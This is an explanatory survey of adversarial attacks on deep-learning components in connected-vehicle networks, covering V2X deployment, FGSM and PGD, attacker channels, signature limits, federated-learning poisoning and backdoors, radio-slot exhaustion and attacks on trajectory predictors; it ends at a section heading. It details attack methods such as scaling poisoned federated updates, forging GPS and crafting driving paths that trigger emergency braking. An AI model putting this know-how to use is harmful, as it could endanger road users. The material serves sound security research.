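# Adversarial attacks on deep learning in connected-vehicle networks: which components are exposed and what an attacker could change

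## What connected vehicles use deep learning for, and how such models are fooled

The Internet of Vehicles (IoV) is a network in which vehicles, roadside equipment and cloud services exchange data. It grew out of vehicular ad hoc networks, in which passing cars and roadside transmitters form short-lived radio links, and now extends to distant servers. Researchers have proposed deep learning for much of the software that processes this data, including software that forecasts congestion, predicts the movement of nearby cars, times traffic lights and detects false messages. A deep-learning model is a neural network, a long series of simple calculations with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that a computer fits to examples.

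A small, deliberately chosen change to a neural network's input can turn a correct output into a wrong one. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. In a vehicle network, many of a model's inputs come from outside the machine that runs it, from sources such as other people's cars, roadside sensors and phones. Whoever controls one of those sources can change part of the input without breaking into the machine.

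### The parts of the network

Inside a car, small computers for the engine, brakes, steering and dashboard exchange short data frames over a shared cable, usually a controller area network (CAN) bus. An on-board unit connects this in-vehicle network to outside networks. In the traditional architecture described in *Machine Learning for Security in Vehicular Networks* (Talpur and Gurusamy, 2021), the on-board unit collects the vehicle's speed, coordinates and distance to nearby objects. It sends data by short-range radio to other vehicles or to a roadside unit, a fixed transceiver that often stands at an intersection. A cellular base station takes over where no roadside unit is in range. Roadside units and base stations connect to an edge network, whose servers are close enough to the road to answer quickly. The edge network connects to a backbone network and the cloud, where operators can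 run jobs that need data from a whole city. A trusted authority registers the participating vehicles.

Vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication covers the wireless links in this system. The US Department of Transportation (USDOT) uses the term for messages that vehicles exchange with one another, with pedestrians, cyclists and other road users, and with roadside infrastructure. Engineers name each link after what the vehicle connects to: V2V for another vehicle, V2I for infrastructure such as traffic signals, V2P for a pedestrian's device, and V2N for the telecom network that delivers navigation data and software updates.

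The basic unit of V2V traffic is the safety message, a short broadcast in which a vehicle reports its position, speed and heading several times a second. American standards call it the basic safety message (BSM), and European standards call it the cooperative awareness message (CAM). According to the journalist Shivam in *What is V2V, India's connected vehicle system to make roads safer*, a receiving car can use these broadcasts to alert its driver to emergency braking ahead, an impending collision, a wrong-way driver or an approaching emergency vehicle. The technology is attractive because the sender may be behind a lorry or round a bend, where no camera could detect it, but this also means that the receiver often can't check the message against its own camera. Vehicles can sign their messages, but Talpur and Gurusamy note that authentication does not establish whether the value in the message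 is real.

### Deployment in 2026

The United States is moving vehicle messages from Dedicated Short Range Communications (DSRC), a relative of Wi-Fi, to cellular V2X (C-V2X), under technical rules set by the FCC (2024), the country's communications regulator. Under a later notice by the FCC (2025), roadside units must stop using DSRC on 14 December 2026. USDOT (2024) released a national deployment plan in August 2024. According to USDOT's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone* (2026), three federal showcase sites in Arizona, Texas and Utah must demonstrate that their systems perform safely and securely before they receive money for the next phase of a $60 million programme. Texas held its demonstration in July and Utah in August, and Arizona's is due later in the year. Both completed demonstrations gave emergency vehicles priority at signals and warned drivers who were about to run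 a red light. The Arizona project plans to connect 750 physical and virtual roadside units to about 400 vehicles in transit, emergency and freight fleets, according to RCR Wireless News' *DoT releases national V2X plan*.

Europe has more equipment in regular use. The European Commission's *Analysis of the Member States' 2025 ITS reports* (2026) counts about 5,900 roadside units. Services cover 32,700 km of the trans-European road network, but 12,000 km of that is reached only through the mobile phone network. Some governments concluded that their services no longer met the legal definition of cooperative transport systems because they did not use secured and trusted messages. Europe still lacks common rules. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), Parliament and Council blocked a regulation on the subject in 2019,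 and work on new specifications has only begun; in the meantime, 16 member states coordinate through a platform named C-Roads.

As for the cars, Volkswagen's *A milestone for greater road safety* (2025) puts the company's production of equipped vehicles at more than two million. A Toyota engineer whom Traffic Technology Today quotes gives 2.5 million equipped vehicles on European roads, which would make one manufacturer responsible for most of them. (His figure for roadside units, around 3,000, is about half the Commission's, so the vehicle figure deserves some caution too.)

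China has built the most roadside equipment but has put comparatively little in its cars. 5GAA (2025), the industry association for cellular vehicle communication, lists a government notice on pilots for "vehicle-road-cloud integration", the policy under which cities equip their streets. *China C-V2X* (2026), by the analyst firm TechInsights, reports 20 cities with full coverage and over 11,000 roadside units, but fewer than 30 mass-production car models with a C-V2X radio and vehicle penetration of around 4% in 2025. Carmakers have a reason to wait, since each module adds hundreds of yuan to a vehicle's cost, according to an estimate in China Daily's *Smart cars, roads and online cloud integration urged to improve safety*.

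All of these figures measure radios and coverage, not how many vehicles or traffic signals process what they receive with a neural network. Most European services so far only inform the driver. CINEA, the EU agency that funds many of them, lists roadworks warnings, speed limits on the dashboard, weather alerts and advice on what speed to drive to catch a green light. C-Roads members are still working towards a later stage, which the European Commission calls "Day 2", in which vehicles share what their sensors perceive.

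### The learned components

*Securing Tomorrow's Smart Cities* (Jain, Tihanyi and Ferrag, 2024) surveys how researchers use deep learning in the Internet of Vehicles (IoV), and a few designs recur. Convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, process camera pictures. Recurrent networks, such as long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, process a series of readings in order and carry forward a summary of the earlier ones. Deep reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, with a numerical reward for good results. The components below combine these designs and differ a good deal in their inputs and in who acts on their outputs.

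Trajectory classification assigns one label to a finished trace, which is a list of positions with their times. The label may be a mode of travel (car, bus, bicycle) or a style of driving. A wrong label corrupts a planner's statistics or a service's profile of its user, but does not by itself change how a car moves.

Trajectory prediction affects a car's driving more directly. The model receives the last few seconds of a nearby vehicle's positions, often with a map of the lanes, and returns that vehicle's likely positions over the next few seconds, commonly as several candidate paths with a probability for each. An automated car's planner then chooses a path for the car around the predicted ones. If the model predicts that a nearby vehicle will be in the car's lane, the car brakes. Researchers usually score these models by the average distance, in metres, between the predicted and actual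 positions.

Traffic forecasting does something similar for a city. Suppose 200 road sensors each report average speed every five minutes. An hour of readings gives the model 12 × 200 = 2,400 numbers, from which it might predict the speed at each sensor over the next hour. Many models also take in the road network as a graph, so that a slowdown on one road affects the forecast for the roads that feed it. Navigation services and traffic control centres can use these forecasts to route vehicles.

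A road-condition classifier uses a camera image to classify the road surface ahead as, for example, dry, wet or snow-covered, and gives a probability for each class. The car can use the result to adjust its speed or warn vehicles behind it. Useful training images of bad roads are scattered across many vehicles, so the classifier is well suited to shared training.

At a signalised intersection, a learned controller receives the number of vehicles waiting in each lane and the current signal phase. It outputs the next phase or how many seconds to hold the green. Engineers train it in a simulator and reward it for short queues or short delays. In older installations, the counts come from wire loops under the asphalt or from cameras; with V2X, they can come from the vehicles' own messages. Every decision changes the queues that the controller receives as input a few seconds later, so the effect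 of an error can grow or fade, and a single decision is not enough to tell which will happen.

Cooperative perception merges sensor data from several vehicles so that each can detect more than it could alone. The model takes in the car's own camera or lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser pulses), the data other vehicles send, and their positions, which it needs to align the data. It outputs a list of objects with their locations and sizes. Designs differ in what the vehicles transmit. Raw sensor data preserves the most detail but uses the most bandwidth. A list of finished detections uses little bandwidth but omits anything the sender failed to detect. As a compromise, many research systems send learned features, the intermediate numbers inside the sender's network, which no person can inspect for plausibility.

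Two components protect the rest. A misbehaviour detector takes a series of safety messages from one sender and checks whether they are false despite having correct signatures. An easy case is a car that reports a speed of 100 km/h while its reported position stays fixed. An intrusion detector labels network traffic as normal or as some type of attack. On the CAN bus, it uses the identifiers, timing and contents of successive frames, while on other networks it uses statistics about connections. Both detectors are often neural networks, so an attacker can try to fool them by the same methods as any other model.

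The survey by Jain and colleagues also covers driver monitoring, predictive maintenance and voice assistants built on large language models. These systems get their inputs mainly from the car's own sensors and its occupants.

### How an attacker fools a model

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input to a model already in use, without changing the model itself. Jain and colleagues list "adversarial attacks" and "evasion attacks" as separate dangers, but their descriptions overlap because both involve manipulated inputs that produce a wrong output. How the attacker finds the right change depends on what they know about the model. In the white-box setting, they know the model's weights and can calculate the effect of any change exactly. In the black-box setting, they don't know the weights, but they can send queries and observe the outputs, or train a surrogate model to imitate the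 target and design the attack on that. Attacks designed on a surrogate often work on the target too, because models trained for the same task tend to make similar errors.

The white-box calculation borrows its tool from training. To train a network, a program first expresses the error of the output as a single number, the loss. It then computes the gradient, which gives for every weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose, and it shifts the weights so that the loss falls. An attacker computes the same gradient for the inputs instead of the weights, and shifts the inputs so that the loss rises. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step:

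x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here x is the original input, y is its correct label, L is the loss and ∇ₓ L is its gradient with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, +1 or −1. The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), is the largest change the attacker may make to any single input.

Using only the sign of each gradient entry is the best choice when no input may change by more than ε, even though it discards the information about which inputs matter most. For small changes, the loss rises by roughly the sum of each input's change multiplied by its gradient entry. This sum is largest when every input moves by the full ε in the direction of its gradient entry's sign, and it then equals ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries.

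That argument treats the loss as a straight slope, and in a deep network the slope bends. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y))]

The step size α is smaller than ε. The projection Π moves any input that is more than ε from its original value back to the limit. For example, with a budget of one metre on a vehicle's reported positions, an attacker might take twenty steps of 10 cm each, and no position would end up more than a metre from where it began. PGD usually finds stronger attacks than FGSM, but it needs one gradient calculation per step.

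Small changes to many inputs can add up to change a model's output. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, and assigns one label if the total score is above zero and another if it is below. Suppose the score is +0.10 and there are seven inputs, each with a weight of +0.2 or −0.2, so the absolute weights sum to 1.4. The attacker lowers each input that has a positive weight by 0.1 and raises each input that has a negative weight by 0.1. One such change lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, which is too little to change the label. All seven together lower it by 0.1 × 1.4 = 0.14, so the score falls from +0.10 to −0.04 and the label changes.

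Random errors of the same size would almost never take the score below zero, because they mostly cancel out. There are 128 ways to move seven inputs up or down by 0.1 each, and only one of them does so. The total effect of coordinated changes grows in proportion to the number of inputs, whereas the typical effect of random ones grows only with its square root. With 700 inputs of the same weight, a coordinated change of less than 0.001 per input is enough to take a score of 0.10 below zero. A model's tolerance for ordinary sensor noise is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour under attack.

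The arithmetic assumes that the attacker can change every input, which is seldom true on the road. Someone who controls one of the 200 sensors in the forecasting example sets only 12 of the 2,400 numbers. The changes must also be physically possible, so a car can't jump sideways between two messages, and the number of vehicles in a lane must be a whole number. A realisable attack uses only changes that a real attacker could make through the channel it controls, and many attacks that succeed mathematically are not realisable. The size of the budget also needs checking. A one-metre shift in a reported position is within ordinary satellite-positioning error, but adding twenty invented vehicles to a lane is not a slight change, even if a paper calls the result an adversarial example.

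In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the training data, or the updates that participants contribute during training, so that the finished model gives wrong outputs even on inputs that nobody has tampered with. A backdoor is a more selective form of poisoning, in which the model behaves normally until the input contains a trigger that the attacker chose, such as a particular pattern in the corner of an image. Ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal the backdoor because their data lacks the trigger.

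Federated learning creates its own opportunity for poisoning. In each round, a server sends the current model to a number of vehicles. Each vehicle trains it on its own data and returns only the changed weights, which the server averages into the next version. The raw data never leaves the car, which Jain and colleagues count as protection against data breaches, but this also means the server can't inspect it. If ten vehicles take part with equal shares, the server divides each update by ten. An attacker who controls one vehicle can cancel this by multiplying its update by ten, unless the server limits the size of the updates it accepts.

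### What each kind of test can establish

Most experiments in this field run on recorded data. The researcher alters a stored input and compares the model's output before and after. This can show cheaply, over thousands of cases, that a model is sensitive to a given change, but not whether a wrong output would lead to a collision or a traffic jam. The usual measure, the attack success rate, also varies between papers, because some count any wrong answer and others only a particular one. In a closed-loop simulation, the model's output moves the simulated vehicle or changes the signal, which alters the next input. Researchers can therefore see whether an error grows, fades or causes a crash, but only for the drivers, sensors and radio conditions built into the simulator, and they often simply assume that the attacker has access. Trials with real vehicles can test whether the false signal survives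 real radios, sensors and timing and reaches the model, which researchers tend to assume in simulations. These trials are expensive and have to be safe, so they involve few cars, few places and low speeds. A successful trial shows that an attack is possible, but not how often it would occur. Observing deployed services shows how the systems people actually use behave, including any filters and fallbacks the operator has added. However, an outsider can rarely tell whether a neural network or a simpler rule produced the behaviour, and can't rerun the same traffic without the attack.

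## Who can reach a model's inputs, and what they can change

An attacker who has worked out how to fool a model must still get the altered data into it. In a vehicle network, each route in allows only some changes. Researchers describe these conditions in a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is and what they can do. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute, classifies attacks by the stage of a model's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For vehicles, it helps to split capability into the channel the attacker controls and the changes they can make through it. The threat model then specifies both, along with the attacker's knowledge and goals.

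In *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026) simulate a learned traffic-signal controller at a four-way intersection. The controller receives the queue length and the first vehicle's waiting time for each of eight lanes, 16 numbers in total. The attacker controls the reports from one of the four approaches. They know the queues and waiting times on that approach and the current signal phase, but nothing about the other approaches or the controller's weights. They can raise the two queue lengths reported for their own approach, up to a fixed number of invented vehicles per lane. They want either to disrupt traffic or to get more green time for themselves.

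The errors an attacker needs to cause in a model's output depend on the attacker's aim. Causing a crash may take only one large error at the right moment, whereas causing congestion takes errors that persist for minutes. A driver who wants a green light gains only from errors in one direction. Someone who wants to escape detection needs the detector to keep giving the label "normal".

### The attackers

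An attacker with only a car can change the input to another car's trajectory predictor. Automated cars track the vehicles around them with cameras and lidar, so a driver who swerves slightly or brakes in a chosen pattern supplies part of that input. The attacker needs no radio or credentials, and digital signatures can't prevent the attack because the positions are true. However, the attacker's car must be in view of the target and can follow only paths that its tyres and engine allow, and the driver shares the risk of any collision.

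An outsider with a transmitter can forge satellite-positioning signals. According to *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (Pham and Xiong, 2020), GPS signals contain nothing that directly authenticates their source, so a receiver can compute a false position from counterfeit ones. The deceived car then broadcasts that position under its own valid signature, so the attacker needs no V2X credentials and the car appears to be at fault.

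A participant with valid credentials can send false messages. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (Medam, 2026), a design paper without experiments, calls this participant an insider attacker. The insider may own the vehicle or may have taken over its on-board unit, an attack listed in *A Survey of Security Threats and Trust Management* (2026). Either way, the insider chooses the position, speed, heading and brake status in their own messages, but can't alter another car's signed message without invalidating its signature.

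An attacker who controls several false vehicle identities, called Sybil identities, can fake a whole queue of traffic or outnumber the genuine vehicles when software compares reports from several senders.

A compromised roadside unit or sensor gives an attacker wider reach than a compromised car, because many vehicles rely on it and it may summarise their reports before a model receives them. A hacked camera that counts waiting cars can report an occupied lane as empty. *Mode 0* (2026) proposes a unit that may send vehicles mandatory safety messages. It treats theft of that unit's credential as the most serious case, because the resulting false orders would pass every authenticity check.

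A member of a federated training fleet attacks the model before it goes into use. In *Safeguarding Federated Learning-based Road Condition Classification*, Liu and Papadimitratos (2025) assume that registered vehicles agree to relabel their own road images, for example from "ice" to "dry", and then train on the false labels in the ordinary way. These vehicles can't read other members' images, compromise the server or influence which vehicles it selects in each round. But the paper assumes they can make up almost half of the fleet, which would be much harder to arrange than the relabelling.

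The last attacker is inside the car's own network. Every unit on a CAN bus receives every frame, and Pham and Xiong point out that the frames have no field for authentication or for the sender's identity. One compromised unit can therefore read all the traffic and broadcast false data to the rest. Someone with physical access can get in through the diagnostic port found in almost every modern car, while a remote attacker would first have to break into a unit with an outside connection. V2X signatures don't prevent this attack, because the false data enters before the on-board unit composes its message.

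### What a signature proves

V2X messages carry digital signatures. The sender computes a signature from the message and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A certificate is an authority's signed statement that the public key belongs to an enrolled device.

*A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes the US design. Each device first obtains an enrolment certificate, which it uses to request others. A registration authority validates the request, and a separate authority issues pseudonym certificates, which contain no real-world identifier. The car signs its safety messages with one pseudonym certificate and changes to another at intervals, for example every five minutes, so that eavesdroppers in two distant places can't easily tell that they heard the same car. Before acting on a message,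 the receiving car verifies the signature and then the chain of certificates leading back to a trusted root authority. Separate organisations run the parts of the system, and at least two would have to collude to track a vehicle.

Europe uses a similar arrangement. Devices hold enrolment credentials and authorisation tickets, and a central trust list defines which authorities may take part, according to the *EU CCMS Security Policy* page from ISO/TC 204, the international standards committee for transport systems.

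The number of pseudonyms per car is a compromise between privacy, storage and security. In an early US trial, each certificate was valid for its own five-minute period, so a car would need 105,120 certificates a year, and the average commuter would waste more than 95% of them. Brecht and colleagues recommended at least 20 certificates that are all valid for the same week, or about 1,040 a year. They acknowledge that this lets someone who compromises one device pose as several vehicles at once. The privacy protection makes this worse because it is meant to stop anyone nearby from working out that two pseudonyms belong to the same car. The design assumes that secure hardware protects the private keys.

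A valid signature shows that an enrolled device signed the message and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the car is at the position given in the message. The designers of the US system knew this, and Brecht and colleagues list "authenticated bogus messages" among the threats the system must counter.

They concluded in their risk assessment that the main danger was drivers switching the system off after too many false warnings, and that hacking the credential system posed no direct risk to life. This conclusion depended on the assumption that V2V applications would only notify the driver and would never control the car or manage traffic. That assumption still holds for most of the European services in use, but not for a signal controller that counts vehicles from their messages or an automated car that brakes for an object only another car has reported.

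Signatures do still exclude a great deal. Someone who buys a radio but has no enrolled device can't produce a message that passes verification. Receivers can also reject old messages that an attacker has recorded and sent again, by checking when and where the sender generated them. (Medam also counts sequence numbers among the defences against such replays, but according to *Mode 0* the messages in that security standard have none.)

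Signatures also make it possible to exclude a misbehaving device later. In the US design, a car that notices an anomaly reports it to a misbehaviour authority, which analyses the reports and decides which devices to revoke. The authority adds those devices to a certificate revocation list, and receivers then reject their messages. The registration authority also refuses them new certificates. Linkage values in the certificates allow all of a car's remaining pseudonyms to be revoked efficiently without exposing the ones it used before it misbehaved. 5GAA's *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025) still includes a misbehaviour authority, linkage authorities and a signer for revocation lists.

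Revocation can begin only after misbehaviour detectors, whose weaknesses a later section covers, detect the false message. It also comes too late for the first victims. Safety messages arrive every 100 milliseconds, while revocation requires reports, a decision and the distribution of a list to the whole fleet, which takes time and bandwidth according to *Secure V2V and V2I Communication in Intelligent Transportation using Cloudlets* (2020). When *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) compared the two systems, European standards were weaker because they defined only passive revocation, in which the authorities deny a vehicle further certificates but the vehicle can keep using those it already holds. If the false position came from forged GPS signals, revocation would remove the deceived car and leave the attacker free to choose another. Certificates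 therefore hinder a long campaign by an insider more than they prevent a single well-timed false message.

### Which changes are realisable

An attacker who sends false reports at the intersection can add phantom vehicles to their own approach, but can't erase real ones or edit the reports from other approaches. Saleh and colleagues therefore let the attacker change only two of the controller's 16 inputs, and only upwards.

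They also measured the effect of removing the restriction. In both cases, the attacker knew the controller's weights and had a budget of ten vehicles per lane. With realisable changes only, the average waiting time rose from 5.2 to 17.0 seconds. When the attacker could raise or lower any of the 16 numbers, it rose to 56.4 seconds. The unrestricted result therefore overstates the delay a roadside attacker could add by a factor of more than four (about 51 seconds instead of 12). These figures come from one simulated intersection in a preprint, and the factor will differ elsewhere. But an unrestricted attacker's best attack will always be at least as strong as a realisable one, because every realisable attack is also available to that attacker.

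Saleh and colleagues classify seven earlier attacks on signal control. By their classification, three of the seven alter the controller's internal state or the reward it learns from, rather than a message someone could send, and six involve several attacking nodes. The classification also serves to show that their own attack is new, but the distinction between altering a controller's internals and altering its messages is sound. A test that doesn't limit what the attacker can change still gives engineers a useful upper bound on how badly a controller can fail. It becomes misleading when a paper presents that bound as the likely effect of a dishonest driver.

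Whether an attacker can make a change depends on the channel, not on the size of the change. An attacker who has taken over the roadside unit that compiles the reports from all four approaches can erase vehicles, so the 56-second result is much more realistic for that attacker.

To invent 10 vehicles in each of two lanes, an attacker needs only one stolen credential if a single node reports the queue lengths for the approach, but 20 Sybil identities if the roadside software counts individual safety messages. Saleh and colleagues don't specify which applies, and they don't claim that one authenticated car could appear as 20. Under the 2018 US design, one compromised car's 20 weekly pseudonyms would be just enough, provided that the software accepted each as a separate vehicle and the attacker could access the keys.

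### Attacks that withhold data

Some attacks on vehicle networks block or delay a model's input data without falsifying it. A jammer, for example, obscures radio messages with noise, so the receiver gets less data, but the messages that arrive intact are unchanged. *Analyzing the Impact of Adversarial Attacks on C-V2X–Enabled Road Safety* (Ashik and Hossain, 2026) studies a less conspicuous attack that keeps data from arriving on time. Despite "adversarial" in the title, the attack targets the radio schedule rather than a neural network.

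In the direct mode of 5G-based C-V2X, vehicles allocate the radio channel among themselves. Each vehicle listens for slots that others have reserved, picks a free slot of time and frequency, and reuses it for a series of regular messages. The attacker uses standard equipment, transmission power and priority, but sends far more often than normal, potentially as often as every millisecond, and reserves a different slot each time. Other vehicles treat those slots as taken, so they have more difficulty finding a free one. Unlike a jammer, the attacker doesn't damage messages that already have a slot.

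In the paper's model, a vehicle looking for a slot has a probability P of finding one in each millisecond. If the attacker occupies a fraction x of the slots, the probability falls to (1 − x)P and the average search takes 1/((1 − x)P) milliseconds. When P is 1, an attacker who takes 90% of the slots lengthens the average search from 1 to 10 milliseconds, which hardly matters. On a crowded road where P is already 0.1, the same attack lengthens it from 10 to 100 milliseconds. At 70 km/h, the average speed in the paper's highway simulation, a car travels almost two metres in 100 milliseconds.

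Ashik and Hossain measure the attack's effect by the age of information, the time since the sender generated the newest message that the receiver has. The usual measure of radio quality, the share of transmitted messages that arrive, does not capture this effect because it excludes messages still waiting for a slot. By Ashik and Hossain's analysis, the attack can push time-sensitive driving applications up to 15% below their required level of service.

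A trajectory predictor that works from old positions may well give worse predictions. But the attacker can't choose the error, and the receiver can tell how old each message is from its timestamp, whereas a freshly signed false position looks like any other. An attacker could also combine the two methods, since denying honest cars radio slots might remove some of them from a count, which a sender of false reports can't do alone.

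### Exposure by component

The table below applies the threat model to the learned components of a vehicle network. The consequences it lists are plausible, assuming no other check stops the wrong output before a vehicle, driver or traffic signal acts on it. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri argue in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that such checks are often limited in automated vehicles, where perception feeds planning and control with little or no human oversight. The last column gives the strongest kind of test in which researchers have attacked the learned component itself through the channel in that row. It excludes trials that show only that a forged signal can reach a car.

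| Component | Channel exposed | What can be changed | Output affected | Plausible consequence | Strongest kind of evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory classification | Position traces uploaded by phones or vehicles | Points in the attacker's own trace | Mode of travel or driving style | Wrong travel statistics or user profile | Recorded data |
| Trajectory prediction | Motion that other cars observe; safety messages | The attacker's real path or reported position | Predicted path of a nearby vehicle | Needless braking or a collision | Driving simulation |
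| Traffic forecasting | Road sensors; reports from vehicles and phones | Speeds or counts from the sources the attacker controls | Forecast speed or congestion | Poor routing and new congestion | Recorded data |
| Road-condition classification | Updates from a federated training fleet | Labels on the attacker's own images | Class of road surface | Excessive speed on a dangerous road | Recorded data |
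| Signal control | Reports from vehicles and roadside equipment | Number of vehicles on the attacker's approach | Next phase or length of green | Long queues on other approaches | Closed-loop simulation |
| Cooperative perception | Sensor data, features or object lists from other cars | The attacker's own contribution | List of detected objects | Braking for a phantom or missing a real object | Real-world experiments |
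| Misbehaviour detection | Safety messages | Contents and timing of the attacker's messages | Verdict on whether a message is false | Cars accept false messages or report honest senders | Recorded data |
| Intrusion detection | CAN bus and other network traffic | Identifiers, timing and contents of the attacker's traffic | Label of normal or attack | An intrusion continues unnoticed | Recorded data |

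## Tests on recorded trajectories: misread travel patterns and wrongly predicted movements

Researchers have used recorded tracks to attack both the trajectory classifier, which labels a finished track, and the trajectory predictor, which forecasts a nearby vehicle's movement over the next few seconds. Of the two errors, only a wrong prediction can directly make another car brake or swerve.

### Misread travel patterns

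*The Security of Internet of Vehicles Network* (IEEE Network, 2021) reports attacks on classifiers that detect the mode of a trajectory from GPS data. The researchers borrowed three attacks from image recognition, because GPS coordinates, like pixel values, are continuous numbers. Two were white-box attacks: the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and the basic iterative method, which repeats FGSM in small steps. The third, the one-pixel attack, needs no access to the model's weights. It changes a single pixel in an image, so its natural counterpart in a trajectory is a single recorded point. The experiment aimed to find out whether adversarial examples exist in this field, and it showed that small changes made the networks give wrong labels with high confidence.

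To measure how closely an altered track resembled the original, the researchers used dynamic time warping (DTW). This method pairs the points of two tracks in order, but lets one point pair with several points of the other track, and looks for the pairing with the smallest total distance. If d(aᵢ, bⱼ) is the distance between point i of one track and point j of the other, a program fills in a table by the rule

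D(i, j) = d(aᵢ, bⱼ) + min[D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1)]

and the last entry is the DTW distance between the whole tracks.

Suppose a vehicle's positions along a straight road, one second apart, are 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 40 metres, and the altered track gives 0, 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. Four of the six positions differ by 10 metres, but the DTW distance is zero because DTW pairs every position with an equal one, even if they were recorded at different times. This is useful for comparing routes, but the vehicle now appears to have waited at the start of the road instead of at the end, and the timing of stops helps distinguish a bus from a car. A small DTW distance therefore shows that the route has hardly changed, but it doesn't show that the vehicle's movement along the route is similar.

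An attacker can carry out this kind of attack without driving anywhere, by editing their own trace before the phone uploads it. The edits need only pass any plausibility checks the service runs, though the two gradient attacks also require the service's model or a good surrogate. UTCIA, a later black-box attack listed in the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), needs neither. It targets trajectory representation learning, in which a network condenses each track into a short list of numbers for other software to use. Its perturbations are universal, meaning that one pattern of changes works on many tracks. But one person's false trace hardly affects a city's travel statistics, so an attacker would need many accounts to distort them.

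### Measuring a wrong prediction

The usual score for a trajectory predictor, the average distance between predicted and actual positions, is called the average displacement error (ADE). Researchers often add the final displacement error (FDE), the distance at the last predicted moment:

ADE = (1/T) Σₜ ‖p̂ₜ − pₜ‖  and  FDE = ‖p̂_T − p_T‖

Here p̂ₜ is the predicted position at step t, pₜ is the actual one, and T is the number of predicted steps.

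Neither distance shows the direction of the error, which matters to the car behind or alongside. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore added four measures: the average deviation to the left, right, front and rear. A prediction too far to the left suggests a lane change that isn't happening, and one too far back suggests braking.

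### The 2022 attack on prediction

Zhang and colleagues describe their attack as the first on trajectory prediction for automated vehicles. The attacker drives an ordinary car near an automated one and follows a path that looks normal but produces a bad prediction. In the white-box version, a program computes this path by projected gradient descent (PGD), adapted to driving:

1. It takes a recorded track and adds a small random shift to each of the attacker's past positions.
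2. It multiplies all the shifts by the largest factor between 0 and 1 that keeps the track within every limit.
3. It runs the predictor on the altered track and computes the error, using ADE, FDE or one of the four directional measures.
4. It takes a gradient step that makes the error grow.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 up to 100 times and keeps the track with the largest error.

The first limit is that no position may move by more than one metre. Lanes in the datasets are about 3.7 metres wide and cars about 1.7 metres, so a car in the middle of its lane has one metre to spare on each side. The other limits apply to speed, acceleration along and across the direction of travel, and the rate at which each acceleration changes. Zhang and colleagues computed the mean and standard deviation of each quantity over the dataset and rejected any track in which a value was more than three standard deviations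 from its mean.

The black-box version replaces the gradient with particle swarm optimisation, which needs only the predictor's outputs. Ten candidate sets of shifts, the "particles", move through the range of allowed changes, each drawn towards the best results that it and the rest of the swarm have found so far. On Apolloscape, a dataset of city driving, this version did about as well as the white-box attack. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the small search space. The predictor takes six past positions on that dataset, so the attacker chooses only 12 numbers.

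The attacks targeted three trajectory predictors, FQA, GRIP++ and Trajectron++, on two city-driving datasets, Apolloscape and nuScenes, and one highway dataset, NGSIM. A second version of Trajectron++, which also takes a map as input, brought the number of model-dataset combinations to ten. The tests used 100 randomly selected scenarios from each dataset. On average, the white-box attack raised average displacement error (ADE) by 167% and final displacement error (FDE) by 150%.

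These averages combine very different results. The ADE of Trajectron++ on Apolloscape rose from 1.31 to 7.11 metres. The ADE of GRIP++ on NGSIM rose only from 7.29 to 9.24 metres, but its error was already large without an attack. Accuracy on normal tracks did not reliably predict robustness. Trajectron++ was the most accurate of the three without an attack, yet FQA had smaller errors under attack on two of the datasets. FQA relies mainly on the last two positions, so shifts to the earlier ones have little effect.

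In 62.2% of the attacks, the average deviation exceeded 1.85 metres, or half a lane width. Zhang and colleagues consider a deviation of that size likely to have real consequences, because the last predicted position then probably lies in a different lane. But the threshold misses some serious errors. If the sideways errors at six successive predicted positions are 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 metres, they average 1.75 metres and the attack falls below the threshold. Yet if the car actually stays in the middle of its lane, the last predicted position is 1.15 metres inside the next lane.

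Their case study shows the same problem. They limited the shifts to half a metre and attacked every prediction over three seconds. The average deviation to the left rose from 0.18 to 1.27 metres, still well below the threshold. But the predicted path crossed that of the automated car, and under the planning rules of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, the car would brake at 12 m/s² to give way. That is harder than the software's normal maximum and could cause a rear-end collision. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Robust Trajectory Prediction*, set the threshold far lower, at 0.3 metres, which they say is enough to enter the adjacent lane on American local roads. The success rate therefore depends heavily on the threshold the researcher picks.

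The attack's success also depends on how long it has to last and how far the attacker can shift positions. An automated car makes a new prediction several times a second, so a single bad one may be replaced before the car has slowed much. On Apolloscape, 53.6% of deviations exceeded 1.85 metres when the attacker needed to spoil only one prediction, but 22% did when the same path had to spoil every prediction for three seconds. With a position limit of 0.2 metres instead of one metre, the share for a single prediction was 27%. The headline figure of 62.2% is therefore for the easiest version of the attack.

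To compute the path in advance, the attacker has to predict where the surrounding vehicles will be. When Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker such predictions instead of the true movements, the attack kept 95% of its effect. They also attacked Apollo 6.0 in a driving simulator, where the Apollo car wrongly predicted a lane change and braked. In another example, the attacker's car was actually changing lanes, and the crafted path delayed the correct prediction by 2.5 seconds.

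### Paths that a car could drive

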